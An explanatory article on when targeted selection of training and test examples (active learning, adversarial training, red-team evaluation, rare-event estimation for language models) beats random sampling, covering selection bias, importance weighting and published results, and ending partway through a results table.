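# When targeted selection of adversarial training examples beats random sampling and when it backfires

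## How examples are selected and what random sampling offers

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph tagged with the name of the object it shows, or a prompt that someone has marked as harmful or harmless. Unlabelled examples are usually cheap, but labelling them is expensive because a person has to look at each one, so anyone who builds a training set must decide which examples to label. The simplest policy is random sampling, which gives every available example the same chance of selection. Targeted selection instead uses a rule to favour some examples, usually those that a model finds hard.

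Suppose a team wants to train a filter that spots harmful requests to a chatbot. It has a million candidate prompts (the pool) and can label 1,000 of them (the budget). If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random draw of 1,000 will contain one harmful prompt on average, and about 37% of such draws will contain none. The team therefore has good reason to search for harmful prompts instead. But a filter trained mostly on harmful prompts may misjudge the ordinary ones that make up nearly all of its input, and the team cannot tell whether the search helped unless it knows what a random draw would have given.

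### Three forms of targeting and their baselines

The team could use a rule to choose which existing prompts from the pool people label. The fair comparison is a random draw of the same size from the same pool, with the same model and training procedure. One draw is not enough because results vary by chance. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard and cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings.

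It could also have people, or another model, write new inputs that make the filter fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or finds in order to cause a failure. In adversarial data collection, people write such inputs while querying the model they are trying to fool. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. When inputs are newly written, there is no pool to sample from, so the baseline is ordinary collection, in which similar writers produce examples on the same subjects without a model to fool. It is unclear whether the two sides should match in number of examples or in cost, because an input that fools a model generally takes longer to write.

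Invented examples have produced mixed results. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a 1992 experiment in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them sensibly. The survey also describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the materials cost of randomly generated ones. The robot got its labels from experimental results instead of human judgement, so even unusual experiments could be labelled.

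Finally, the team could keep the dataset as it is and give some examples more weight in training. The baseline is equal weights on the same data. Reweighting saves no labeling, since the examples are already labeled, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the weights have to change.

### One round of active learning

Active learning is the most studied way of picking from a pool. It proceeds in rounds, and a model's own scores decide what people label next. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, simulated it on datasets whose labels they hid from the models until a model "asked" for them. A round runs as follows:

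1. People label a small random sample, the seed set. Lowell and colleagues used 2.5% of the pool.
2. The team trains a model on the labels it has. This current model makes a prediction for every remaining example, and an acquisition function turns each prediction into a score.
3. People label the examples with the best scores.
4. The team adds the new labels to the training set and retrains. The updated model then scores what is left, and the next round begins.

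With 1,000 labels, the team might use 100 for a random seed set and 100 in each of nine later rounds. So even active learning starts with random sampling, which can be a problem when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, only about one seed set in ten will contain a harmful prompt, and a model that has never seen one has little basis for guessing which unlabeled prompts are harmful.

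When the start goes well, targeted selection can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In an artificial example from Settles, with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, a simple classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 that it selected by uncertainty. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts in an online discussion archive, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random sampling and 81% with uncertainty sampling. Settles picked both examples to illustrate the method's potential, so they don't show the typical gain.

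### Acquisition functions

The loop depends on how examples are scored. In the table, p(y) is the probability that the current model gives to label y for an example, and y₁ and y₂ are its most likely and second most likely labels. H is entropy. A committee is a set of C models, all trained on the labels so far. p_c is one member's prediction, and p̄ is the average of all members' predictions.

| Rule | Score of an example | People first label |
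|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p(y₁) | the highest |
| Margin | p(y₁) − p(y₂) | the lowest |
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) | the highest |
| Committee disagreement | H(p̄) − (1/C) Σ H(p_c) | the highest |
| Diversity | distance to the nearest labelled example | the highest |

Least confidence, margin and entropy are all versions of uncertainty sampling, which labels the examples on which the current model's prediction is least certain. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. If the filter gives three prompts probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 of being harmful, their entropies are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.08 bits. The second, for example, is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1). The 0.5 prompt is labelled first, and the 0.99 prompt will probably never be labelled. Skipping the 0.99 prompt is sensible if the filter is right about it, but if the filter is confidently wrong, uncertainty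 sampling will miss the mistake, which matters a good deal when the purpose is to find failures.

The three uncertainty rules rank examples identically when there are two possible labels, but can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose the filter sorts prompts into harmless, violent and fraudulent, and gives the first prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the second 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin selects the first prompt (0 against 0.1). Least confidence selects the second (0.6 against 0.5), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1.00). Settles reports mixed results from experiments that compared the rules, and suggests that the best choice may depend on the application.

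Committee disagreement addresses a different weakness. When a single model gives a probability of 0.5, it may lack data, or the example may be too ambiguous for any amount of data to settle. Suppose a committee of two models scores two prompts. Both models give the first prompt a 0.5 probability of being harmful, while one gives the second prompt 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5 for each prompt, so both have an entropy of 1 bit and plain entropy sampling cannot distinguish them. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the first prompt, the individual predictions each have an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement is 0. For the second, they each have an entropy of 0.29 bits, so disagreement is about 0.71. Labeling the second prompt would show that one of the models is badly wrong, whereas labeling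 the first might provide no useful information.

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues derived this score as the information a label is expected to give about the model's parameters, and named it BALD. An older method measures how far each committee member's prediction is from the committee average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that the two methods give the same quantity. A cruder variant, vote entropy, considers only the label each member votes for and takes the entropy of the vote shares.

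None of these scores considers what else is in the batch. Neural networks make that a problem, because one new label barely changes them and retraining is expensive, so people have to label many examples per round. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued that the most uncertain examples in a pool tend to be correlated. A hundred labels may then go to a hundred near-copies of one confusing prompt. Their remedy ignores uncertainty and looks for a labelled set S that leaves no example far from a labelled one:

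choose S to minimise maxᵢ min_{j in S} Δ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here Δ is the distance between two examples, normally measured in the network's internal representation of them. In practice, an algorithm repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far, and this distance is the diversity score in the table.

Such a rule works only as well as its distance measure. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* that it often did worse than random sampling on complex data with networks other than convolutional ones, which are designed for images. Their method, BADGE, combines diversity with uncertainty. For each example, it computes how the network's last layer would change if the network's current guess were the true label. That change is small when the network is confident. BADGE then draws a batch that favours large changes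 in different directions.

### The threshold example

Targeted selection looks best in a textbook problem where 1,024 examples are sorted by a single measurement, every negative comes before every positive, and the task is to find where the labels switch. Once a person labels the middle example, it is clear which half contains the switch, and the other half needs no labels. Repeating this ten times narrows 1,024 examples to one, so about 10 labels are enough to find the switch.

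Ten random labels would leave about 170 examples undetermined on average. Pinning down the switch exactly requires labels for the examples on either side of it, and a random draw needs about 725 labels to have an even chance of including both. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives the general result that an error rate below ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) labels with binary search, an exponential saving.

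The search rests on strong assumptions. A clean threshold must exist, its existence must be known in advance, and every label must be right. If the first label is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half, and the remaining nine labels cannot correct the error. There must also be enough unlabelled examples near the threshold to locate it, and the problem must have only one dimension. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) notes that with two measurements and a straight line between the classes, active learning is no better than random sampling in the worst case.

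Dasgupta shows why with points on a circle. All of them are positive except for a small slice, which contains a share ε of the points and could lie anywhere. Each label from outside the slice rules out only one of its possible locations, so any rule for choosing which points to label needs on the order of 1/ε labels. Rare failures of a model can look a lot like this, with nothing to guide targeted selection until the first one is found. Dasgupta's own procedure for the circle labels points at random until it has found one of each class, and only then uses binary search to find the edges of the slice.

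### What random sampling gives

The most obvious advantage of a random sample is that it resembles the population it came from. If 100 of the team's 1,000 random prompts are harmful, the team can estimate that about 10% of the pool is harmful, give or take two percentage points, and the margin would be the same for a pool of ten million. The team can also use these labels to measure how often a filter errs on ordinary traffic, as long as the labeled prompts are kept out of training. A thousand prompts chosen because a model was uncertain about them would not give either estimate directly, because choosing them this way introduces sampling bias, a difference between the selected examples and the prompts the model will receive in use.

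Random sampling also needs no model, so labelling can start without training one first, and the labelled set does not reflect a model's blind spots. Settles warns that a training set built by active learning is tied to the model used to select it and may be less useful for a different kind of model. This matters in practice because labelled datasets tend to outlast the models first trained on them.

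Random sampling also serves as a baseline, and it has proved hard to beat. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a targeted method in preference training, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the language model learns to favour answers of that kind. The targeted method chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. Both methods were allowed the same number of judgements. Across tasks in harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, targeting did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

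Targeting did help in one fragile case, the small model Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Some random runs collapsed, and under one judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points with random sampling but rose by 0.06 points with targeting. The study tested only one selection rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the largest models. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's own answers are informative enough that a random handful gives most of the benefit.

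### Average-case and worst-case goals

Whether targeting "works" also depends on what the model is for. Standard training minimises the average loss over the population, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on an example x with correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Random sampling suits this goal because the average over a random sample estimates the average over the population. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random. For example, filter A might misjudge 1% of ordinary prompts and 40% of attacks, while filter B misjudges 2% and 10%. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, A errs on 1.04% of all prompts and B on 2.01%. A is therefore better on average, but B makes a quarter as many errors against someone who sends only attacks.

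Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with correct labels or responses, aims at the attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel of an image by a tiny amount. The inner step searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer step trains the model on the changed example with its original label. The search then repeats against the updated model. The formula takes the worst case only over δ and averages over examples. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no allowed attack will succeed, but attacks outside S may still succeed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*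 (2026) likewise describes the benefit as robustness to the types of attack used in training. Robustness, meaning performance on inputs chosen to defeat a model or drawn from unfamiliar sources, is therefore always specific to particular kinds of input.

A training goal can also sit between the average and the worst case. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weighted each adversarial example in proportion to exp(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and a smaller τ gives high-loss examples more weight. An example with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1 when τ = 1, but only 1.2 times when τ = 10. Their method, WARDEN, adjusts τ during training and leaves the attacks, data and training budget unchanged, so comparing it with equal weighting isolates the effect of the weights.

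On the language model Mistral-7B, where the original training method had left many weaknesses, the weighting cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.12% to 20.63%. Gains were smaller where the original method was already strong. The test set had only 40 harmful requests, so differences of a point or so mean little. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut the attack success rate to zero, but it scored only 65% on a test of harmless requests because it had learned to refuse too much.

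## The bias that selection introduces and when to correct it

A model learns by reducing an average loss, and selection changes which examples make up that average. Standard training aims to minimise the population risk, r, which is the expected loss over all the inputs the model will meet. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of r, as long as it wasn't used in training. Some samples overestimate r and others underestimate it, but these errors cancel out over many samples. They no longer cancel when a selection rule favours hard examples.

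Suppose a filter has a loss of 0.1 on the easy 90% of a large pool of prompts and a loss of 1.0 on the hard 10%. The true mean loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19. If half the selected prompts are hard, the unweighted mean is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55, nearly three times the true mean. Labeling more prompts will not help if every new batch has the same mixture. Weighting each prompt by its group's share of the pool divided by its share of the selection corrects the bias. Easy prompts get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and hard ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted mean is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.19.

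In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) worked out how to calculate these importance weights for active learning and applied them to linear regression and neural networks. They also informally surveyed 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that two acknowledged the bias and none corrected it. Their results suggest that the other researchers lost little by ignoring it.

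### The LURE estimator

A real team does not know which prompts are hard. It does know how likely its own rule was to pick each one, provided that the rule involves some chance, and the usual importance weight is the inverse of that probability. In active learning the usual weight isn't quite right, because people label each example only once and the set of candidates shrinks with every pick. Farquhar and colleagues' levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, allows for this:

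R_LURE = (1/M) Σ v_m L_m, summed over m = 1 to M

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 )

N is the size of the pool, M is the budget, L_m is the loss on the m-th example picked, and q_m is the rule's probability of picking that example at that step. Since N − m + 1 examples are still unlabelled at step m, (N − m + 1) q_m is how many times more likely the rule was to pick this example than a random draw. With random sampling this ratio is 1, so the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. The hard prompts above make up 10% of the pool and 50% of the selection, so their ratio is 5 and the bracket is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

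The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as people label more of the pool. In a huge pool it is close to 1, which gives the hard prompts their weight of 0.2. In a pool of 10 with a budget of 5, the same bracket at the first step would give a weight of 1 − 0.8 × 5/9 = 0.56. If people label the whole pool, every weight is 1 because there is nothing left to correct. In a simpler version of the estimator, early picks counted for more than late ones. The "levelling" prevents this by keeping the average weight at 1 at every step.

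Correction can also reduce noise. In the example, each weighted loss is either 0.18 or 0.20, whereas a random draw gives 0.1 or 1.0. The standard deviation per label falls from 0.27 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the selection probabilities are proportional to the losses, the estimate equals the pool's mean loss exactly, however few labels there are. This is impossible in practice because the losses aren't known beforehand, but selecting by good estimates of them gives part of the benefit.

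### Examples that the rule never picks

The correction requires every unlabelled example to have a non-zero chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for examples that are never selected. If the rule could never pick half of the hard prompts, which are 5% of the pool, the corrected estimate would average 0.14 instead of 0.19. Strict top-k selection labels only the k highest-scoring examples and gives all others zero probability, so weighting cannot fully correct its bias.

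Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into probabilities or mixing in random picks, for example by choosing at random 10% of the time and taking the top-scoring example otherwise. Mixing makes correction possible but can waste most of the budget. In a pool of a million, an example reached only by random picks has a tenth of the chance it would have under random sampling and gets a weight of about 10, while the top-scoring examples get weights close to zero. With a budget of 1,000, the corrected estimate would depend almost entirely on about 100 random picks. Spreading the probability over many promising examples avoids most of this waste.

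Training can also fail when the rule never queries one group of points. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes data in four groups along a line. From left to right, the first group holds 45% of the points, all negative. The second holds 5%, all positive. The third holds 5%, half negative and half positive, with the negatives on the left. The fourth holds the remaining 45%, all positive. The classifier must pick one threshold and label everything to its right positive.

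A small random seed set will probably come from the two large groups. Ten random points, for instance, have a 60% chance of missing the second group. The first threshold then falls in the third group, and since the rule queries the point nearest the threshold, every later query falls there too. The classifier keeps classifying the second group as negative with high confidence because it never receives a label that could correct it. Even with an unlimited budget, its error rate ends up at 5%, although a threshold to the left of the second group would give 2.5%.

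Adding random picks alone would not fix this. Of 1,000 labels, 100 of them picked at random, about five would come from the overlooked group and several hundred from the negative half of the third group. A threshold that minimised unweighted errors would misclassify the five. Importance weights would restore both groups to their true proportions, so minimising the weighted errors would select the better threshold. A more flexible classifier, however, could draw several boundaries and get both groups right without weights.

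Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to cluster the pool first, then sample at random within clusters, drawing more from those with mixed labels. They concede that this can still do worse than random sampling if the most mixed cluster stays mixed no matter how many more labels are collected.

### Correcting the bias during training

In a regression experiment, Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data. The pool had 101 points, five of them in a small cluster away from the rest, and the selection rule favoured points far from those already labelled. These unusual points pulled the unweighted line away from the best overall fit. Adding weights brought the line close to the one the whole pool would have given, and the loss on new data was nearly optimal after only a few labels. The team repeated the selection 1,000 times, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

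They trained the neural network, which had about 80,000 parameters, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made the task harder by randomising 10% of the labels and making zeros 100 times as common as nines. Starting from 10 random labels, they added one example at a time, chosen with probabilities based on BALD, the committee-disagreement score. After every third label they trained separate networks on the same examples, with and without the weights.

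When they used LURE only to measure the loss of a fixed network, it removed the bias, and its variance was similar to or lower than that of the naive average. Using it for training made the test loss and accuracy slightly worse. Performance was similar or slightly worse with images of clothing, balanced digits and a different type of Bayesian network. These comparisons are all between different weightings of the same selected labels, so they do not show whether targeting beat random sampling.

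Why would a better estimate of the loss produce a worse model? Farquhar and colleagues blame overfitting. A flexible model fits its own training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes the loss too high. The two errors partly offset each other, so removing only the selection bias can leave a larger total error. They measured the overfitting part as

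overfitting bias = r − R_LURE(θ*)

where θ* stands for the trained parameters and r for the trained model's population risk. If the corrected training loss is 0.05 and the population risk is 0.19, for example, the overfitting bias is 0.14. It was small next to the selection bias in the regression, about the same size in the digit experiment, and much larger with the clothing images. This fits the explanation, though three settings are not many.

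A follow-up the same year, *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021), tested this more directly. It used networks that average the predictions of shallower and deeper versions of themselves and favour the shallow ones when data is scarce. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, these networks overfit less than a standard alternative. On at least some datasets, the selection bias was larger than the overfitting bias. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the rest of the argument depends on the version given here.) Correcting the selection bias should therefore have helped, but it had no visible effect on test performance.

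Murray and colleagues propose that the weights reduce bias but add variance, because the trained model depends more heavily on a few examples, and that these two effects cancel. Fitting a straight line takes so little data that the extra variance hardly matters. They also argue that overfitting is a kind of variance, which adds to the total error and cannot cancel a bias. They did not test this explanation separately, and it fits the digit experiment only loosely, since LURE's variance there was no higher than the naive average's. But that experiment measured variance on a fixed network, and the variance of a trained network may behave differently.

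Another, simpler reason may be that a network that can fit every training example can bring every loss close to zero, however the examples are weighted. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication from 2025, found that weighting had a strong effect early in training, which then faded. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but only when the training classes were balanced. This would explain why correction does nothing, but not why it sometimes does harm.

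Heavy weights can do harm in principle. van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, constructed a dataset with two dense clusters inside a sparse ring of outliers, where each outlier had the opposite label to its nearest cluster. Their method labelled each example with some probability and weighted it by the inverse of that probability, so an example with a 1% chance of being labelled would get a weight of 100. When the method chose from 500 unlabelled examples, the final classifier's error averaged 4.2%, against 2.8% with random sampling. With 10,000 examples, the error averaged 2.1%, against 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had skewed the classifier.

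This effect was hard to produce on purpose. The ring had to have just the right density, and it caused no problems for two kinds of linear classifier. On four existing datasets, dropping the weights improved the results in quite a few cases but made them worse in others. Van Tulder and Loog also used one type of classifier to select the examples and another to learn from them, which adds a separate difficulty.

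Overall, the case for correcting the bias during training is good for simple models that cannot fit all the data, but weak for neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues argue that their small network makes the negative result stronger, since larger ones have more room to overfit. That is plausible, but their network had 80,000 parameters, and the result may not hold for a language model that has billions and has already learned from other data.

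### How the bias can reduce errors

The 1994 study that introduced uncertainty sampling compared classifiers trained on 999 selected examples with classifiers trained on all 319,463. The classifiers trained on the selected examples did better on average in 6 of 10 categories. This advantage cannot come from needing fewer labels, because the full dataset included all the selected examples.

Mussmann and Liang (2018) offer an explanation in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*. People usually want a classifier with a low error rate, which is the average of the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). This loss is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a substitute such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the prediction is. The model with the lowest logistic loss may not have the lowest error rate.

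A small shift of the decision boundary changes the predicted labels only of examples close to it. These examples alone determine whether the shift lowers the error rate, and they are the ones that uncertainty sampling selects. Mussmann and Liang show that, under some technical conditions,

E[ ∇ℓ(z, θ) ] = η ∇Z̃(θ)

Here z is an example chosen by uncertainty sampling, ℓ is the substitute loss, Z̃ is a slightly smoothed version of the population error rate and η is a positive number. On average, each new label therefore moves the model towards a lower error rate, even though training only minimises the substitute loss. If the benefit of selection comes from this effect, weighting the examples back to their population shares would remove it.

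Uncertainty sampling can get stuck at a local minimum of the error rate, where every small change to the model raises the error but a large one would lower it. In an artificial problem with four clusters, it settled at error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two examples it started from. Minimising the logistic loss gave about 20%, so the bias from selection could halve the error or double it. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the learner that overlooks a group is stuck in the same way.

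Mussmann and Liang also ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 real datasets, with seed sets ranging from 2 to 7,000 examples. On most datasets, its average error was higher than random sampling's for most seed sizes. Larger seed sets lowered the average error and made the results less variable. The bias can therefore help, but not reliably, and a larger random seed set is a sensible precaution. The mathematics assumes a convex loss, as in logistic regression, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

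### Estimating failure rates from targeted tests

None of these complications arise when evaluating a trained model, because overfitting to the test examples is not an issue. Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting the bias whenever targeted examples are used for evaluation. Without this correction, a red-team set made up of attacks would overstate how often filters A and B from the previous section make errors in ordinary use, and it would reverse their ranking.

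Weighting cannot correct selection bias in most red-team sets. People or models write the prompts rather than drawing them from a pool with known selection probabilities, so the weights are undefined. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined only relative to a threat model, which specifies a distribution over attacks. Comparisons between two systems' success rates therefore often lack a sound basis. A rate of 30% describes how often these attackers succeeded with these methods. That may be what a developer worried about attackers wants to know, but it is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

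Random testing directly estimates the failure rate in use, but it takes many prompts when failures are rare. If 300 random prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much evidence a single evaluation can give about such rare events.

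Targeted testing with known selection probabilities can reduce the number of labels needed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used LURE to estimate the average loss of language models with up to 70 billion parameters on text-classification tasks. A second model, which needed less compute, predicted the labels, and test examples were more likely to be chosen if those predictions implied a high loss for the model under test. With up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one ten times larger.

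The method did poorly in one setting, a sentiment dataset with many wrong labels. Both models probably score a mislabelled example as easy, so it is unlikely to be selected, and when it is, its large loss gets a heavy weight. Berrada and colleagues also give a way to judge the accuracy of an estimate from a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

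Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, go further by using a cheap model's predictions for the entire pool. They compute the loss that each prediction would imply, L̃, and its pool average, R̃, and replace each true loss L in LURE with

L − λ(L̃ − R̃)

The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are bad. If the predictions are good, the term removes much of the variation between examples. With the same selection probabilities and the best value of λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 would remove 81% of the variance. The method beat earlier ones on tabular data and image classification. It still mixes in random picks to keep every example's selection probability above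 zero.

Both studies estimate average losses, which is easier than estimating a failure rate of one in a million. Language models allow another approach because they assign a probability to every output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a single prompt and draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model, which produces harmful ones far more often. It then uses importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. If these probabilities are 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100, the weight is 0.0001. The main difficulty is building an unsafe model that fails in the same ways as the tested model, because the estimate omits any harmful answer that the unsafe model never gives.

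Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of using a second one. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. In methods of this kind, if one partial answer is continued four times, each continuation carries a quarter of that answer's weight, so the total probability is unchanged. In experiments on safety-related tasks, this method gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain repeated sampling.

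*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability for one prompt doesn't show how often users send prompts like it. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a team needs either a random sample of real prompts or a targeted sample of them for which it recorded each prompt's probability of being selected.

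## Image classification: small and large labelling budgets

In Mussmann and Liang's experiments, uncertainty sampling did better when it started from a larger random seed set. Deep networks depend even more on the starting labels. With few or none, rules that rely on the current model's scores often do no better than random sampling, which is called the cold-start problem. The usual explanation is that a network trained on a handful of images gives unreliable uncertainty estimates. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue instead, in *Active Learning on a Budget*, that typical examples work better at small budgets and uncertain ones at large budgets, so uncertainty sampling would fail at small budgets even with good uncertainty estimates.

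### An easy region and a hard region

The argument starts from a simplified model in which a share p of the inputs lies in an easy region and the rest in a hard one. Each region has its own learner, so labels from one do not help in the other. E(m) is the expected error in the easy region after m labels from that region. The hard region has the same learning curve, slowed by a factor α, so its error after m labels is E(αm). If α is 0.1, the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error.

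With m labels in total, random sampling puts about pm in the easy region and (1 − p)m in the hard one. The overall error is

p E(pm) + (1 − p) E(α(1 − p)m)

Suppose the team moves a few labels from the hard region to the easy one. The first term falls and the second rises, each at a rate that depends on E′, the slope of the learning curve. The move lowers the overall error if

p |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) |E′(α(1 − p)m)|

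Under this threshold test, the team should oversample the easy region when the left side is larger and the hard region when the right side is larger.

Hacohen and colleagues work through an example in which E(m) = e^(−m), the easy region holds 80% of the data and α is 0.1. The test becomes 0.8e^(−0.8m) > 0.02e^(−0.02m), which simplifies to e^(0.78m) < 40, or m < ln 40 / 0.78 ≈ 4.7. Oversampling the easy region helps up to that point, and oversampling the hard region helps after it. At m = 10, the error is about 0.03% in the easy region and 82% in the hard one, so more labels from the easy region would barely reduce the error.

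Here m is the total number of labels, in an arbitrary unit. One unit of m in the easy region divides the error there by e, or about 2.7. If a real classifier needed 100 labels for that reduction, the crossover would come at about 470 labels. The crossover also depends on p, α and the shape of the curve. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023), used p = 0.5, α = 0.05 and E(m) = e^(−0.1m), which puts the crossover at about m = 63. None of these values comes from data, so the model predicts a reversal but not when a real task will reach it.

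A region can count as easy just because it is common. If p is 0.8 and α is 1, both regions need the same number of labels to reach a given error, yet oversampling the larger one still helps until m is about 2.3. The argument therefore applies to typical examples as well as simple ones. The model also assumes that the error would fall to zero everywhere with enough labels, which excludes examples that can't be learned however many labels there are.

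### How TypiClust selects images

If a network with ten labels cannot measure its uncertainty, it cannot measure its certainty either. Hacohen and colleagues therefore look for typical images, meaning those with many similar neighbours. Their method, TypiClust, works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the pool with a self-supervised task, which needs no labels. In one such task, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Similar images end up close together in its internal representation.
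2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus new labels to buy. With 10 labels in hand and 10 to add, there are 20 clusters, and at least 10 of them contain no labelled image.
3. Go to the largest clusters that contain no labelled image and choose the most typical image in each. An image's typicality is 1 divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

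People then label the chosen images, and the next round repeats the clustering with more clusters. No step needs a trained classifier, so TypiClust can choose even the first images to label, while most other selection rules need a randomly chosen labelled set to start from.

Both the clustering and the typicality score matter. The most typical images in a pool tend to be near-copies of one another, and choosing them without clustering did worse than the full method. Choosing a random image from each cluster also did worse.

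### Results with a few labels per class

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on several versions of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. They compared it with random sampling and seven other rules, including entropy, margin, BALD and BADGE. The main experiments ran for five rounds, each adding an average of one or five labels per class. TypiClust far outperformed random sampling, while the other seven rules matched random sampling or did worse. TypiClust still led when it started from a random seed set, as the other methods did.

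The largest gain came with semi-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled as well as labelled images. With 10 labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, accuracy averaged 93.2% over three runs, 39.4 points above random selection.

Much of that gap probably comes from missing classes. Ten random images from ten equally common classes cover only 6.5 classes on average, and a classifier is unlikely to recognise a class missing from its labelled examples. TypiClust's choices were close to balanced across classes, but it also clearly beat random draws that were forced to include every class equally, so class balance cannot explain the whole gap. The gain is much smaller without semi-supervised training. In the follow-up, a network trained only on 200 labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 34.1% with TypiClust and 31.8% with random sampling.

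### Accurate uncertainty also fails

Hacohen and colleagues tested the usual explanation of the cold-start problem. They trained an "oracle" network on all of CIFAR-10 with every label and used its margins to score each image's uncertainty. They then trained new networks, starting with 10 labelled images and adding 10 per round according to the oracle's scores. Averaged over 100 networks, choosing the images with the highest uncertainty scores did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

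Poor uncertainty estimates are therefore not the whole explanation. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that noisy estimates may even limit the harm done by the ordinary rules, by making their choices closer to random. However, the oracle measured which examples are hard for a fully trained network, and these may not be the ones a network with 20 labels is most uncertain about. The test still shows that a better-trained scorer would not be enough to fix uncertainty sampling at these budgets.

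### Telling which regime applies

Hacohen and Weinshall compared the rules at three budgets. The table shows some of their results as average percentage accuracy over 10 networks. Each rule chose only the last 100, 1,000 or 5,000 labels of the total.

| Dataset | Labels | Random | TypiClust | Least confidence | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 31.8 | 34.1 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
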